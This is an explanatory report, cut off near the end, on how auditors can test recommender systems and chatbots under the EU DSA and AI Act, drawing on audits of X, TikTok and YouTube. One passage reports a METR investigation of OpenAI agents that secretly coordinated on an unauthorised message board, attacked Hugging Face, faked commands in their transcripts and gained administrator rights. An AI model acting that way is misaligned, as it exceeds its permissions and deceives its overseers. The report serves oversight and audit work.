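| Definitions of Grok's labels | IV | The full set of labels, including the political ones |
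| The identifiers of Grok's topic categories | III | Which topic each score refers to |
| The source of the table of evergreen posts | IV | What makes a post evergreen |
| The process that fills the evergreen video index | III | Which videos the system can retrieve regardless of age |
| The source of the gold, grey and legacy checkmarks | IV | How X assigns them |
| The code of the video carousel | IV | How X selects, filters and ranks those videos |
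| The real values of 30 ranking weights | II | Which kinds of engagement the system rewards |
| The switches for Grok, Phoenix, evergreen channels and logging | II | Which of these run at all |

The inventory is most useful as a list of things to request. For example, in 2023 the code multiplied the scores of posts from accounts with a blue checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. The current product no longer uses those boosts, but the checkmark is still one of Navi's inputs, and its effect is unknown. An auditor who knows this can ask X to score the same posts with the checkmark switched on and off, which is a much smaller request than asking for the whole model.

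### How Grok made the system harder to inspect

The 2023 system used purpose-built classifiers to make its safety decisions. X withheld their weights but published their architecture, so a researcher with access could have studied which posts each one flagged. In the 2025 code, Grok can attach 13 annotations to a post, including whether it is spam, gore or "slop". Four filters can then remove posts based on Grok's classifications. Anyone can read the filters, but the release doesn't define "spam" or "slop", because the classification happens inside Grok.

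Publishing Grok's prompts and weights would help only partly. Because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, an auditor who reran Grok on a post might not get the label that X acted on. X stores the annotations for each post, so the auditor should also ask for the stored labels.

It can also be hard to tell whether a label has any effect. One of Grok's annotations classifies a post as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses it only for metrics, and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter or ranking input that relies on it. But the system can log how many posts of each kind it showed to a particular viewer, and auditors can't tell from the code what else X does with those counts.

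These findings concern the published code, which may differ from what X runs. The Grok annotations are off by default in that code, and only X knows whether they are on in production. X separately published a rewritten recommender in January 2026, but Bekavac and Mayer didn't analyse it.

### Legal routes to the data

Article 40 of the DSA gives regulators the broadest rights. The Commission and the national regulator where the company is based can demand the data they need to check compliance. They can also make the company explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms, including its recommender systems.

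Vetted researchers have to go through the national regulator. It checks their independence, their data security and whether they need the data to study systemic risks or the measures against them, and then sends the company a reasoned request. If the company doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, it has 15 days to ask for changes and must propose an alternative. The article doesn't mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer point out that it doesn't exclude code either, so a request for the real ranking weights would be a good test.

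This route opened only on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect, three years after the DSA became law. AlgorithmWatch's study of Google's AI summaries is an early use of it. The older right to public data has mostly led to disputes. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get such data.

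In December 2025, X became the first company fined under the EU's Digital Services Act. The Commission fined it 120 million euros for three breaches: the deceptive design of the blue checkmark, defects in its public archive of advertisements, and its failure to give researchers access to public data. X's terms of service, for example, forbade researchers from collecting public posts automatically. The fine didn't concern how X ranks posts. Blocking access was a breach in itself, so the Commission didn't have to show that the recommender had harmed anyone. But the fine came 17 months after the preliminary findings, which is too late for a yearly audit.

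Statutory auditors have their own right to data, but they must audit the company's compliance with Article 40. An auditor could compare what researchers requested with what they received, and check how long they waited.

The AI Act describes access to code and models more explicitly. For high-risk AI systems, Article 74 gives the authorities access to documentation and training data first. They can get source code only if they need it to assess compliance and the other evidence has proved insufficient. Annex VII sets a similar condition for notified bodies, the outside organisations that certify some of these systems, before they can examine a trained model and its parameters. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models through APIs or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to do the work. These provisions give DSA auditors no rights,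 but it is sensible for auditors to request access in the same order. A company will find it harder to refuse a request for code when the auditor can show which question the documents and tests left unanswered.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 two AI companies voluntarily offered outsiders much deeper access. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies host outside evaluators. At Anthropic, evaluators would have access comparable to its own risk teams' and could publish their findings. According to Krywko, the company could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like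 access". His promise followed news that OpenAI's autonomous agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A coalition of evaluation groups answered on 18 September with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They set five conditions:

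1. Evaluators must be independent of the company and have full editorial control.
2. Each company should host several organisations with different expertise, and let them make their disagreements known.
3. Evaluators must be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and to speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and within a time limit.
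4. The company must not retaliate against unflattering conclusions, for instance with lawsuits, and funding must be secure enough to survive them.
5. Evaluators must have the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The companies have so far met these conditions only in part. Until at least 5 October, both wanted strict control over publication, according to Reuters reporting cited in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's first report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared three weeks later. METR could freely publish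 its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers know about the redactions because METR had kept the right to disclose that they were made.

OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is narrower. It involves four organisations. One of them, the research nonprofit Transluce, describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. They may not publish results about internal-only models, and OpenAI decides whether they get anything more. Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to employee-level access. A critic told NPR that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards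 exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

None of these evaluators is checking compliance with the DSA, but one of Transluce's terms would suit a statutory auditor well. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. If an audit report included the same information, readers could tell whether the auditor never asked for the logs or asked and was refused.

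## Checking the company's documents and internal controls

A statutory auditor usually examines the company's documents first. Before the audit starts, the company has to describe its internal controls, such as a filter that blocks certain advertisements, a weekly test of a chatbot's answers, or a rule that two people must approve every change to the chatbot's instructions. The auditor needs to know whether each control would work if staff followed it (its design) and whether they did follow it throughout the audited period (its operation). For example, if 40 changes went live during the year and nine have only one approval, the two-person rule failed in operation 22.5% of the time, even if it was well designed.

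### Five techniques from financial auditing

The firms that did the first DSA audits followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for audits of matters other than past financial results. Its methods come from financial auditing, and Solarova and colleagues list five: inquiry, inspection, observation, confirmation and re-performance. The accounting firm BDO used the first three in its audit of X for August 2024 to June 2025, published as *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025).

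Inquiry means asking people who know the system. BDO used it to learn that X bars advertisers from targeting people by sensitive characteristics such as race or religion. Interviews are quick, but the person may be mistaken, or may describe how the system was meant to work rather than how it works.

Inspection means examining a document, a setting, a record or a piece of code. To check compliance with the same duty, BDO looked at the screen where advertisers choose their audience and found no sensitive characteristics among the options. This is better evidence than an interview, but it covers only what advertisers can select. X's own software might still learn to show an advertisement for a diabetes drug mostly to diabetics.

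In an observation, the auditor watches someone carry out a process. BDO followed X's process for labelling advertisements and checked a sample of the ads for the "Ad" mark. However, people tend to be more careful while an auditor is watching.

Confirmation is evidence that the auditor gets directly from a third party. If a company builds its chatbot on another firm's model, the auditor can ask that firm which versions it supplied and when.

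Re-performance means that the auditor independently repeats a procedure the company has carried out. Suppose a company reports that its chatbot got 15 of 500 election questions wrong. The auditor asks the chatbot the same 500 questions, marks the answers and finds 40 errors. Either the chatbot has got worse or the company marked leniently, and the auditor can find out which by re-marking the company's saved answers.

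BDO's list of procedures for testing controls contains only inquiry, observation and inspection. It leaves out confirmation and re-performance, which depend least on what the company tells the auditor.

How much an auditor should test depends on three risks that the delegated regulation defines. Inherent risk is the risk of a breach given the nature of the service and the duty. Control risk is the risk that the company's controls don't prevent or correct an error in time, and detection risk is the risk that the auditor misses it too. In the textbook version, the auditor multiplies the three to get the risk of an undetected breach. If the inherent risk is 50%, the controls miss 40% of breaches and the auditor's tests miss 25% of those, the result is 5%. If the controls turn out to miss 80%, the auditor has to test enough to miss only 12.5% to keep the risk at 5%.

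By this logic, the auditor should aim for the lowest detection risk where inherent and control risk are high. BDO's ratings don't consistently follow it. For the duty to send moderation decisions to a public database, BDO rated both of those risks high but detection risk medium. For the duty to publish a contact point's details, where much less can go wrong, it rated detection risk low.

### What the first auditors checked

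Solarova and colleagues, who are legal and computer science researchers, compared how auditors applied these techniques to four services in the first round of DSA audits. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. The reports all cover August 2023 to June 2024 and run to about 180 pages. Two of the researchers read each report independently. For each service, the team then recorded how the auditor had checked three duties, what evidence it cited, which limits it admitted and what it concluded.

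| Service and auditor | Users' control over recommendations | Protection of minors | Advertisements based on sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (EY) | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Reported that YouTube correctly sorts minors from adults, without a method or an accuracy figure | Checked that the list of permitted targeting options contains no sensitive categories |
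| Facebook and Instagram (EY) | Checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach | Relied on the age that users state | Noted that a contract makes the data controller responsible for the data used in a campaign |
| TikTok (KPMG) | Tried to establish whether the options worked throughout the period, and could not | Gave no opinion on the general duty to protect minors, because of a Commission investigation | Tested whether the system blocks advertisements that contain banned keywords |

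These tests differ greatly in what they can detect. EY's YouTube test shows that the options have some effect, but not how much. A setting that changes nothing would pass EY's Facebook test. KPMG's keyword test can confirm that TikTok blocks an advertisement containing a forbidden word, but an advertiser might still reach the same people based on what they watch.

Among the auditors of the four services, only KPMG asked whether the recommender options had worked all year. It wrote that it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes made" to TikTok's recommender systems. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok's negative conclusions came where KPMG admitted such limits, while YouTube received positive conclusions based on claims without published statistics.

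Four reports by two firms are too few to show that candour leads to worse conclusions. KPMG may simply be stricter than EY, and the unpublished versions of EY's reports may contain the missing figures. KPMG was also right to withhold a positive conclusion without enough evidence. But readers should worry that EY could pass YouTube's sorting of minors without publishing an error rate. Anyone who compares only the conclusions will think TikTok did worse, even though its auditor may just have asked a harder question.

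A year later, BDO used much the same approach in its audit of X. Its main sentence on X's recommender controls matches EY's sentence on Facebook's almost word for word. BDO also noted that users can switch between the "For You" and "Following" tabs, but its published report doesn't describe comparing what the two tabs show. Part of BDO's evidence on the safety of minors was a risk assessment from 2023, the year before the audited period began.

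### Why a control that works today may fail tomorrow

ISAE 3000's techniques suit systems that stay the same until someone deliberately changes them. If a company's accounting software rejects unsigned invoices in March, it will probably still reject them in April. A recommender learns from new data, so it can change without anyone deciding to change it. For example, a platform might estimate users' ages from the videos they watch. If a game popular with 14-year-olds catches on among adults, the model will learn in its next round of training that the game's fans are often adults, and it will classify more teenagers as adults. The age check still runs every day and matches its description, but it has become less accurate.

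A chatbot can get worse even if nobody retrains the model. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a company whose chatbot gives advice in a regulated field and looks up its answers in a collection of 84,000 documents. Over six weeks, the company rebuilt the collection three times, and the share of answers with made-up content rose from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions. The company never updated the chatbot's fact sheet, so an auditor who read it would not have learned of the rise.

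Suppose a platform releases a new version every week, and five of the year's 52 versions break a rule. An auditor who tests one version at random has just under a 10% chance of picking a bad one. Testing 12 random versions raises the chance of finding at least one bad version to about 75%, but the auditor can do this only if the company has kept the old versions.

The delegated regulation requires auditors to report notable changes during the audited period. In its audit of X, BDO reported "No changes to the systems and functionalities audited" over ten months. This is hard to believe of a large recommender system, and in September 2025 X published code for a rebuilt timeline. X may have made all the changes to the timeline after the audited period ended in June, but it would have records of when it made them.

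### What to request instead

The most useful document is a change log, a dated list of all changes that could affect compliance with the duty under audit. For a chatbot, this includes changes to the model, the hidden instructions, the documents it searches and the filters, as well as any experiments on a subset of users. The auditor can use the log to choose which dates to examine, since the days just before and after a large change are the most informative. The auditor should also check that the log is complete, for example by comparing digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a file that change if the file does. If the fingerprint of the chatbot's document collection differs between May and June but the log shows no change to the collection, the log is missing an entry.

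A change log doesn't prove that anyone acted on it. The instructions for Paul and Nandy's advice chatbot were edited three times in eight weeks. The company had stored every version, but none of the edits led to a compliance review.

The auditor should also ask for the dated versions of the system and their settings. An old model that searches today's documents won't answer as it did originally. An old recommender is harder to recreate because its output also depended on what people were posting and watching at the time, so saved records of what users saw may be the only evidence.

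Test results should come with the inputs, outputs, scores, date and version tested. The second system that Paul and Nandy examined wrote marketing copy, and its safety filter stopped 99.2% of openly harmful outputs. When they tried 150 prompts designed to produce claims that were technically true but deceptive, the filter let through 51 (34%). If a company reported only the 99.2%, the figure would be accurate, but an auditor would need the test inputs to see that it didn't cover deceptive claims of this kind.

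Finally, the auditor needs evidence that the control ran. X has a program that sends its moderation decisions to the Commission's database every hour. BDO checked that X had scheduled the program and that the decisions arrived without undue delay. A log of the runs would allow a stricter test, because the audited period lasted 311 days and the program should therefore have run 7,464 times. If the log showed only 7,164 runs, the auditor could ask why 300 were missing and whether they were all due in the same two weeks.

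Some controls cover too little to matter. The team behind the advice chatbot read 50 of its 12,000 answers each day. If 1% of the answers were bad, the chatbot would give 120 bad answers a day, and the team would see one every two days on average.

Other controls never run during the period an audit covers. According to BDO, X reported no cases in that period for 14 of its obligations, so BDO assessed only the design of the controls. These obligations include suspending people who misuse the service, for instance by frequently posting manifestly illegal content. BDO's conclusion on suspensions was "positive with comments", because X had a process in place.

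On a platform as large as X, ten months without a single suspension of this kind needs an explanation. An auditor could ask for a list of every account from which X had removed illegal posts at least seven times. An empty list would mean that no account had qualified for suspension, while a list of 2,000 accounts would mean that the control didn't run when it should have.

### Comparing the paper with the behaviour

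To compare documents with behaviour, the auditor can write down what a user would see if each statement in the documents were true, then check whether the system behaves that way. The auditor also has to start from the legal duty and work back to the documents, because an accurate document can still leave out what the law requires.

For example, the company's model card, a standard fact sheet about an AI model, correctly described the marketing system as generative. But the 3,500 items the system produced each day lacked the machine-readable mark that Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires on AI-generated content. Checking the card for errors would not have revealed the missing marks.

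Paul and Nandy tested their own auditing software on two unnamed systems, so their results are weak evidence of how well it works. Their finding that the mark was missing is more credible, because a separate manual audit found the same thing. Another auditor could repeat the check in minutes by taking items straight from the generator and looking for the mark. Checking the published page would also be useful, because a mark can disappear when someone copies text between programs, and the company would then need a different fix.

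Sometimes the company's statement is wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research on the reasons TikTok gives users for recommending a video. Test accounts that had never left a comment were told "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos they saw. An auditor who accepted these explanations as evidence of how the recommender works would be using one unreliable output to verify another.

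The yearly risk assessments contain many statements to check, and in 2026 more of them concern generative AI. Scott and Jahangir report that most companies still treated AI as an emerging threat in 2025, whereas the 2026 assessments cover it throughout. Google added risks involving people who use AI while thinking about suicide and people who form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. The shopping platform AliExpress warned that AI makes fake reviews harder to detect.

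TikTok said it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. That may not be all the AI-generated video on the platform. TikTok would have labelled 95% of such videos if there were 80 million, but only 25% if there were 300 million. The auditor can't judge how complete the labelling is without estimating the total, for instance by checking a random sample of unlabelled videos.

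An auditor can also reject the reasoning in a risk assessment. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its whole site, arguing that age checks would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI Consulting, its auditor, rejected this argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row.

An auditor should check X's 2026 assessment in the same way. In it, X acknowledges that AI features can lower the cost of making "synthetic intimate imagery", but according to Scott and Jahangir, X treats this mostly as a risk from images made elsewhere. Yet when the European Commission opened its investigation of Grok in January 2026, it observed that the risks "seem to have materialised". The auditor should ask X how it decided that most of the risk came from outside the platform, and request counts of such images made by Grok and of those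 uploaded from elsewhere.

The source of an image determines which controls can work. *Grok Unleashed*, by AI Forensics, a nonprofit that investigates algorithms, lists several of X's measures. One compares images with digital fingerprints of known child abuse material and of intimate pictures shared without consent. This can stop people from reposting a known picture, but an image that Grok has just made won't have a fingerprint on file. Another measure labels manipulated media, which tells viewers that a picture is fake but does little for the person in it. Of the measures listed, only X's proactive detection of forbidden content could catch a new image. An auditor could therefore confirm that fingerprint matching worked perfectly all year and still learn almost nothing about the risk from Grok.

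The audit's scope creates another gap. AI Forensics points out that the DSA covers Grok inside X but not Grok's separate website and mobile apps, where the group found harmful functions still available. X could fix the feature on its platform and pass the audit while people kept making the same images on Grok.com and posting them to X. X's description of the images as coming from elsewhere would then be literally true.

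### Checking that the records are complete

All these comparisons can mislead if the company has handed over only some of the relevant records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) contains a good test for whether records are missing. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining how its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. The agents had coordinated through a message board they weren't supposed to have.

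On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts it had selected of the agents' actions and reasoning, and a reconstructed set of about 150,000 entries from the message board. The researchers asked for more and received about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries. On the second visit, they drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers identified the agent for only three of these. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. The selected transcripts therefore covered only a minority of the attack.

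OpenAI then invited the researchers back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had. It had found these by simply searching for the message board's name, a method that leaves much less room to choose which transcripts to include. In a new sample of 100 messages, the researchers found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more, but could not trace the last one. From this, METR estimated that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

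The method works because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. An auditor of a chatbot can create a second record by sending 100 distinctive questions from ordinary accounts and later looking for them in the company's logs for those days. If only 70 turn up, the logs are missing about 30% of such conversations, and the auditor shouldn't calculate an error rate from the logs until the company has explained the gap.

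With nearly complete records, METR could confirm that about 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Nearly all of them ran on two OpenAI models. The transcripts also supported 13 July as the date the agents lost access to Hugging Face.

METR could not be sure that all the records were genuine. Agents had faked commands in at least 96 transcripts, so that the transcript showed one command while the system ran another. The fakes that the researchers noticed were small experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that hosted it. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the messages in any important way, but can't rule it out. The three researchers also had far too much text to read, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one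 of the two models involved in the attack. METR is not confident that the researchers would have noticed if the model had misled them.

Matters outside the agreed scope included similar message boards that agents had used in training since May, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes. OpenAI published its own report on the attack the same day as METR. The researchers hadn't seen it beforehand, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

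## Testing a recommender system from the outside

An auditor can test some of a recommender's behavior without relying on the company's records. Anyone with an account can record what the recommender shows, and an auditor with many accounts can work out why it shows different things to different people. EY did a little of this in the first DSA audits when it changed YouTube's recommendation options and compared the results before and after. Researchers have run much more extensive tests, mostly on TikTok.

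### Four ways to collect the evidence

The simplest method is scraping, in which software copies public pages or collects the same data through an API. An auditor can use it to count the self-harm videos on a platform and total their views. The totals indicate the videos' reach but not who saw them. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* that such data describe a platform's content and not the behaviour of its algorithm.

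Sock-puppet accounts are the best way to establish cause. If two groups of accounts differ only in their stated age and see different advertisements, age is probably the reason. But sock puppets' feeds don't show what real people see. Sock-puppet studies of YouTube found that watching conspiracy videos leads YouTube to recommend more of them, while studies of real browsing records found that recommendations aren't the main reason people watch extreme videos. Both findings can be true. *Auditing the audits* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2024) notes that sock puppets often follow recommendations blindly, which real users don't.

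An auditor can also run a script on a real user's account, with that person's permission. The account has a real history, so its feed starts out realistic, and the auditor can still change one setting and see what happens. But the auditor sees private data, and the script's behaviour affects what the volunteer sees afterwards. A less intrusive approach combines automated accounts with histories that users have donated. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) used this approach and found that TikTok chose only about 30–50% of videos based on a user's interests and behaviour.

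Data donation gives the best evidence of what users actually see. Users in the EU can request their own data from a platform under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and pass it on, or they can install a browser add-on that records their feed. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's add-on had recorded 16.7 million posts displayed to 739 active Twitter users by January 2024. But volunteers may differ from other users. A donor may also see many betting videos because of age, location or past viewing, and donated data alone can't show which of these is the cause.

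The right method depends on the legal duty. A ban on using certain data to choose advertisements calls for sock puppets, because the auditor has to test whether that data changes which advertisements appear. To judge how many young people a harmful feed affects, an auditor needs donated data or the company's logs.

### A sock-puppet audit, step by step

In December 2025 a team in Bratislava used sock puppets to test whether TikTok shows minors advertisements based on profiling. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit in enough detail to follow each step.

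The team set up four matched pairs of accounts, each with one account for a minor aged 16 or 17 and one for an adult aged 20 or 21. Both accounts in a pair had the same gender and the same interest (beauty, fitness, gaming or politics). The accounts connected through German proxies, relays that made them appear to be in Germany. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) describes a similar set-up that also matched the language and time zone to the proxy.

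The accounts in each pair differed only in the date of birth entered at registration. The team kept the age gap small so that any difference in recommendations would reflect legal status rather than generational tastes.

**Auditors can script each account's behaviour.** Each account searched for its topic, then watched, liked and bookmarked relevant videos until it had watched 25 or considered 51. For the next ten days it spent an hour a day on the feed, engaging with videos on its topic and skipping the rest. A language model classified each video as relevant or not.

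Before the main test, the auditor should check that the platform has learned the interest. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) describes such a check on 25 accounts trained to appear left-wing or right-wing. The researchers collected about 60 recommendations per account and checked whether they leaned the intended way. Without this step, an auditor who finds no difference can't tell whether the platform ignores the attribute or the training failed.

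Auditors should run **control pairs**, which are accounts with identical profiles and behaviour, to measure how much feeds differ by chance. When Mosnar and colleagues ran two identical accounts, the hashtags in their feeds were only 10% similar on average. An auditor who compared one minor with one adult and found their feeds 90% different might have measured only chance variation. The Bratislava advertising audit had no identical pairs, so its smaller differences are hard to interpret.

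The software should record every video in each feed, including the ones it skips, and the accounts being compared should run at the same time. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, kept their accounts running within seconds of each other. They also made at least eight identical runs for each setting they tested, because platforms try out new features on only some users.

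The team labeled the TikTok videos with an AI model, which examined three frames of each video and decided whether it contained an advertisement and, if so, what type and on what topic. Two researchers checked 113 videos by hand and agreed with the model on the type of advertisement about 90% of the time. The model did badly on political videos, so the team dropped the political pair.

A 10% error rate can matter a lot when advertisements are rare. The minor interested in fitness saw 876 videos, 45 of which the model labelled as advertisements. If the model mistook even 5% of ordinary videos for advertisements, more than 40 of those 45 labels could be wrong. An auditor should therefore check the labels separately for each group and each type of item.

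**Comparing the groups and checking the accounts.** Mosnar and colleagues used GDPR requests to see what TikTok had recorded about their accounts. The watch histories matched the accounts' actual viewing almost exactly, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary accounts used only on the website, so an auditor who tests the effect of likes there may be testing actions that TikTok didn't record. TikTok also banned five of the accounts during the study and 15 afterwards.

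Using sock puppets usually breaks a platform's terms of service. Both Bratislava studies argue that Article 40(12) of the DSA permits it for research into systemic risks. A statutory auditor can arrange permission by contract, but the company may then learn which accounts are tests and treat them differently.

### Session length, location and account age

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used their donated data to build a simulated Twitter, where they could vary the audit while keeping the algorithm the same. They compared a feed ranked by predicted engagement with a chronological one. When accounts read ten posts per session, the typical post in the ranked feed was about 11 times as old as in the chronological feed (4.5 hours against 25 minutes). With 50 posts per session, it was only four times as old, because longer sessions in the chronological feed included older posts. Real sessions had a median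 of 30 posts.

The number of accounts a sock puppet followed also affected the results. For those following between 10 and 100 accounts, posts in the ranked feed were 1.7 times as old as in the chronological feed. With realistic numbers of followed accounts, they were almost six times as old. An auditor should take such settings from real usage data where possible, and otherwise test several values.

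Location has a large effect on feeds, though its size depends on the measure. Mosnar and colleagues compared American accounts with accounts in Germany, France, Romania and Ukraine. By a strict measure of shared hashtags, feeds from different countries were mostly about a tenth as similar as American feeds were to each other. A looser measure, which counted any single match, gave about 65% similarity across countries and 80–90% among the American accounts. The auditor should choose the measure before seeing the results. The auditor should also check where the proxies are, since some of the team's weren't in the country the supplier stated.

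A recommender may treat new accounts differently from old ones. In the same study, accounts that liked videos on their topics saw fewer of them at first, but after about 1,000 videos the share rose sharply and overtook that of accounts that only watched such videos for longer. The cause is uncertain because likes were missing from TikTok's records, but an auditor who stopped at 200 videos would have missed the change whatever its cause.

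Results also go out of date. *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (Boeker and Urman, 2022) found that following a creator influenced the feed most. By early 2025, Mosnar and colleagues found that watch time had the most influence. They can't tell how much of the change came from TikTok and how much from differences in method. A DSA audit covers a whole year, so a single test in March is weak evidence of how the system behaved in November.

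### Testing the ban on profiled advertising to minors

Solarova and colleagues reviewed DSA audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found none that reported a behavioural test of Article 28(2). Their paper, *Beyond the Checkbox*, proposes one that uses two groups of sock puppets, aged 14–17 and 18–25, with the same mix of interests, genders and EU locations. Each account searches for its topic and watches videos to build up a history, then uses the platform for up to an hour a day over, for example, 20 days. The auditor counts the advertisements that match each account's interest. If the minors don't get significantly fewer of these than the adults, the auditor concludes that the platform is profiling minors.

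The design is good, but its decision rule can fail a compliant platform and pass one that breaks the law. A small audit often finds no significant difference between minors and adults even where a real one exists, so a compliant platform could fail because the auditor used too few accounts. Now suppose 40% of adults' advertisements match their interests and 25% of minors' do. A large enough audit would find the minors' share significantly lower and pass the platform, although it might still be profiling minors. Article 28(2) bans profiled advertising to minors altogether, regardless of how much of it adults get.

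Comparing minors with other minors is a better test. If the platform ignores their interests, a 16-year-old who watches beauty videos should get about the same share of beauty advertisements as one who watches gaming videos. *The DSA's Blind Spot* used this comparison to audit TikTok. Among adults, it found signs of profiling in the advertisements that TikTok sells. Of these, 19% of those shown to the fitness fan were about fitness, compared with 9% of those shown to the other adults.

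The evidence for minors is thin. TikTok showed the three minors only 28 such advertisements in ten days, while the three adults got more than 500. One of the 21 shown to the beauty fan was about beauty. Three of the seven shown to the gaming fan were about gaming, compared with two of the 21 shown to the other minors. The gaming difference was significant in the team's own test, but the team discounts it because the numbers are so small. An exact test, which suits small numbers better, gives about an 8% chance of a result at least this lopsided if interests played no part.

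Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok's advertising system complies with Article 28(2). The small number of advertisements is consistent with that conclusion, but 28 advertisements across three accounts are too few to establish it. An auditor would need many more accounts because TikTok shows minors so few advertisements.

The audit found much stronger personalisation in commercial videos that TikTok isn't paid to show, such as a creator's paid promotion of a make-up brand. Of the 237 such videos shown to minors, 217 (92%) matched the account's interest. They probably reached the minors through ordinary recommendation, since an account that watches beauty videos gets more of them, and many promote products. The DSA doesn't count these videos as advertisements because the platform isn't paid to promote them. An auditor therefore can't call the personalisation a breach of Article 28(2),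 but can raise it under Article 28(1), the broader duty to protect minors.

Even a large test leaves two gaps. A platform could show a make-up advertisement because the previous video was about make-up, without using anything it knows about the viewer. The auditor can check this by looking separately at advertisements that follow unrelated videos. The test also misses children who register as adults. Covering them would require a third group of accounts, with adult birth dates and teenage behaviour, and company records showing whether the platform's software had detected that behaviour.

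### Testing whether the feed without profiling ignores behaviour

Article 38 of the DSA requires very large services to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that isn't based on profiling. A before-and-after comparison like EY's on YouTube can't show whether the option meets that requirement, because a feed that still used half as much personal data would also look different.

To find out whether the alternative ignores behaviour, the auditor has to compare accounts with different histories while it is on. One group could watch cooking videos and another skip everything. The cooking group should get far more cooking videos before switching to the alternative, and both groups should get the same share afterwards, apart from chance. The accounts should be in the same country, use the same language and run at the same time.

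Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) provide a benchmark for the gap before the switch in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They ran TikTok's mobile app on simulated Android phones. When an account searched for cooking, watched 25 of the results and kept watching the cooking videos in its feed, 89 of the next 200 videos (44.5%) were about cooking. An account that skipped everything got 17 (8.5%). If an auditor's cooking accounts don't show a similar gap in the ordinary feed, the training has failed and the rest of the test is meaningless.

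The auditor should then have the cooking group keep watching cooking videos with the option switched on. A platform might discard the old history but still learn from new behaviour, and a test that ends right after the switch would miss this.

Kaplan and colleagues also developed a way to copy an account's viewing history. They recorded the data the app sent to TikTok about the videos an account had watched, changed it to look like it came from a new account, and sent it again. Four clones received about as many cooking videos as the original. To test compliance with Article 38, an auditor could switch off profiling on one clone and leave it on for another, knowing that both started with the same history.

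The study used clones to test TikTok's "Not Interested" button, which users can reach only through the share menu or by pressing and holding a video. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of what TikTok showed to accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that pressed the button, about the same as for accounts with no cooking history. The button therefore has a real effect, but in two of five later runs on cooking it did no better than skipping.

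An auditor who switches on TikTok's non-profiling option can't rely on TikTok's own explanations to show whether its recommendations still use past behaviour, because those explanations can be false. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) compared the explanations with what their sock puppets had done. They found that TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of its recommendations to an account that had never commented.

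Other reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country", appeared in every explanation, so they could not be used to work out why TikTok chose a particular video. If TikTok can cite behaviour that never happened, it may also leave out real behaviour.

### Why the account is the unit of analysis

Suppose an auditor runs the Article 38 test with 20 accounts that have watched cooking videos and 20 that haven't. The auditor turns on the non-profiling option and records 200 videos shown to each account, or 4,000 per group. The cooking group gets 440 cooking videos (11%) and the other group gets 340 (8.5%), a difference of 2.5 percentage points.

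If the auditor treats the 8,000 videos as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 1.2 to 3.8 points, and the chance of a gap this large if there were no real effect is about 1 in 6,000. The auditor would report that the option still uses behaviour.

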